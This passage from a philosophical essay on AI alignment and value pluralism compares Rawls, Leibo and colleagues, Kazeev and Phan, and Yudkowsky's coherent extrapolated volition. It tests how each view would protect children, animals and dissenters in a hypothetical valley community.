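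Rawls expected the consensus to include only views whose holders are willing to live with others on fair terms. A preserver could meet this condition and still campaign to keep planets empty, as long as she accepted losing under a fair procedure. But someone must decide whether the fair procedure is a vote, an equal division or a lottery. That decision has to apply to all three groups, so they cannot avoid it by living apart.

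### Managing disagreement without expecting it to end

Leibo and colleagues expect less agreement than Rawls did. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the axiom, they argue, researchers should ask how people with different values can live together. Their answer is courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People may go along with these out of habit, because they consider them legitimate, because they benefit or because someone forces them to.

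*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, criticises CEV through Yudkowsky's story about the al-Qaeda programmers. It takes the story to show the fundamentalists and the atheist discovering that they agree on a single extrapolated volition, and objects that real people keep the detailed morality of their own culture. But Yudkowsky's characters agree only to consult humanity's extrapolated volition. The terrorists still expect it to favour Islam, and Yudkowsky says he does not know whether cautious projects with different values would have anything to fight over. The criticism applies better to his general hope that disagreements will shrink.

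Leibo and colleagues propose that communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within "broader societal constraints". They would spread authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. *Positive Alignment*, which shares an author with their 2025 paper, also proposes that individuals and communities decide what their AI systems aim for. It distinguishes guidance people have authorised from guidance experts impose on them. The valley's adults could authorise an AI that supports their way of life, but their children would live with its guidance without having authorised it.

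Much therefore depends on the broader constraints. Leibo and colleagues mention the condemnation of war crimes as a limit that political systems defend for practical reasons, not as a timeless truth. Beating children is probably too common to be condemned as strongly. Their example of school desegregation is more promising. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, the US government enforced desegregation where local people resisted it. Black children gained because an outside power overruled the white communities around them. The valley's children would similarly need an authority above the valley with a reason to act on their behalf.

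Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativism. They argue that although norms vary, researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep conflict under control. But an institution can be very good at preventing conflict without protecting children from parents who beat them or goats from cruel owners, because beaten children seldom threaten the peace and goats never do.

The preservers fit this approach better. Leibo and colleagues expect groups to press their norms on outsiders and consider this often legitimate. Their examples include a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for laws binding everyone. The preservers could lobby, sue and bargain in the same way. This can work as long as no side can simply take the planets, so Leibo and colleagues want to stop any one group or AI from becoming strong enough to dominate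 the rest. But CEV assumes a machine that is already that strong, so courts and legislatures would survive only if the machine supported them.

### A fixed floor with freedom above it

Kazeev and Phan think some limits should not be open to local negotiation. They want AI systems to solve users' problems competently while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, even where most local people would prefer otherwise. Within these limits, systems should adapt to each community's language and customs, and to its values on questions that no external test can settle. For example, an AI should refuse to help arrange a bribe even in Iraq and Lebanon, where fewer than half of World Values Survey respondents said that accepting a bribe on duty was never justifiable.

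Critics can object that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but reply that each part can be tested against something other than popular opinion. People can check accuracy against reality and competence against outcomes. Auditors can test honesty by comparing what a system says with its internal estimates, and lawfulness by checking whether rules apply predictably and to everyone alike. Almost any goal is also easier to reach where people can rely on these qualities.

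This makes the floor easier to check than a list of human rights, but the floor still gives the valley's children little protection. A law allowing every parent to beat a child could pass the lawfulness test if the valley applied it predictably and without favouritism. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. Requiring accuracy helps somewhat more, because an AI could not tell a mother that beatings are harmless when evidence shows they damage children's development and mental health. But we can't measure how much obedience is worth compared with a child's pain, and Kazeev and Phan leave contested goals to the user. They use corporal punishment as an example of a popular practice that AI should not endorse, yet the floor alone doesn't seem to rule out endorsing it.

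The goats are worse off still, because a system can be accurate about their pain and still help with the rite. Kazeev and Phan also designed the floor to limit what AI systems do. An AI that refused to help would not stop the villagers from killing the goats themselves.

The preservers' dispute lies above the floor, since Kazeev and Phan list growth versus conservation among the questions on which AI should adapt to different people. An assistant can give a preserver and a settler different advice, but it cannot satisfy both when they disagree about the same planet.

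### Members who cannot leave

The floor may help most when someone is thinking of leaving. A sixteen-year-old in the valley could ask an AI about life elsewhere, and it would not be allowed to lie to her. But Kazeev and Phan accept that AI systems will obey laws that require them to leave things out. A system should then interpret the law as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission if it legally can. If the valley banned all discussion of the outside world, the girl might learn only that the AI was withholding something. If the valley also banned such disclosures, she would have to find a published description of the restrictions.

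Rawls wanted every child to learn that leaving a religion is not a crime, so that no one would remain a member out of ignorance or fear. Someone who leaves also needs a place to go, a way to get there and the means to live. A superintelligence could easily provide all three, which would make the right to leave much more useful than it has been for most people in history. Even with this help, a person who leaves might still lose their family and friends.

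The right to leave comes too late to prevent some harms. If parents beat children between the ages of five and fourteen, and children may leave at eighteen, the right protects nobody from the beatings. It can even help the custom last. Suppose 30 of every 100 young adults in the valley object to the beatings, and all 30 leave. The 70 who stay all approve, so the next generation of children grows up with no adults who object.

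A lower age limit would help older children, and the machine could ask each child in private whether she wanted to leave. It could also give her influence over other people's preferences about her, as Cederborg suggests, although his exception for concern would favour parents who sincerely believe that beatings are good for her. Infants, goats and villagers with severe dementia cannot ask to leave. They are safe only if someone outside has the power to intervene, and the villagers will want to know who decides when outsiders may do so. If intervention requires the villagers' consent, the goats have no protection. If humanity's combined volition decides, the villagers are again subject to the procedure they wanted to escape, though perhaps on far fewer questions.
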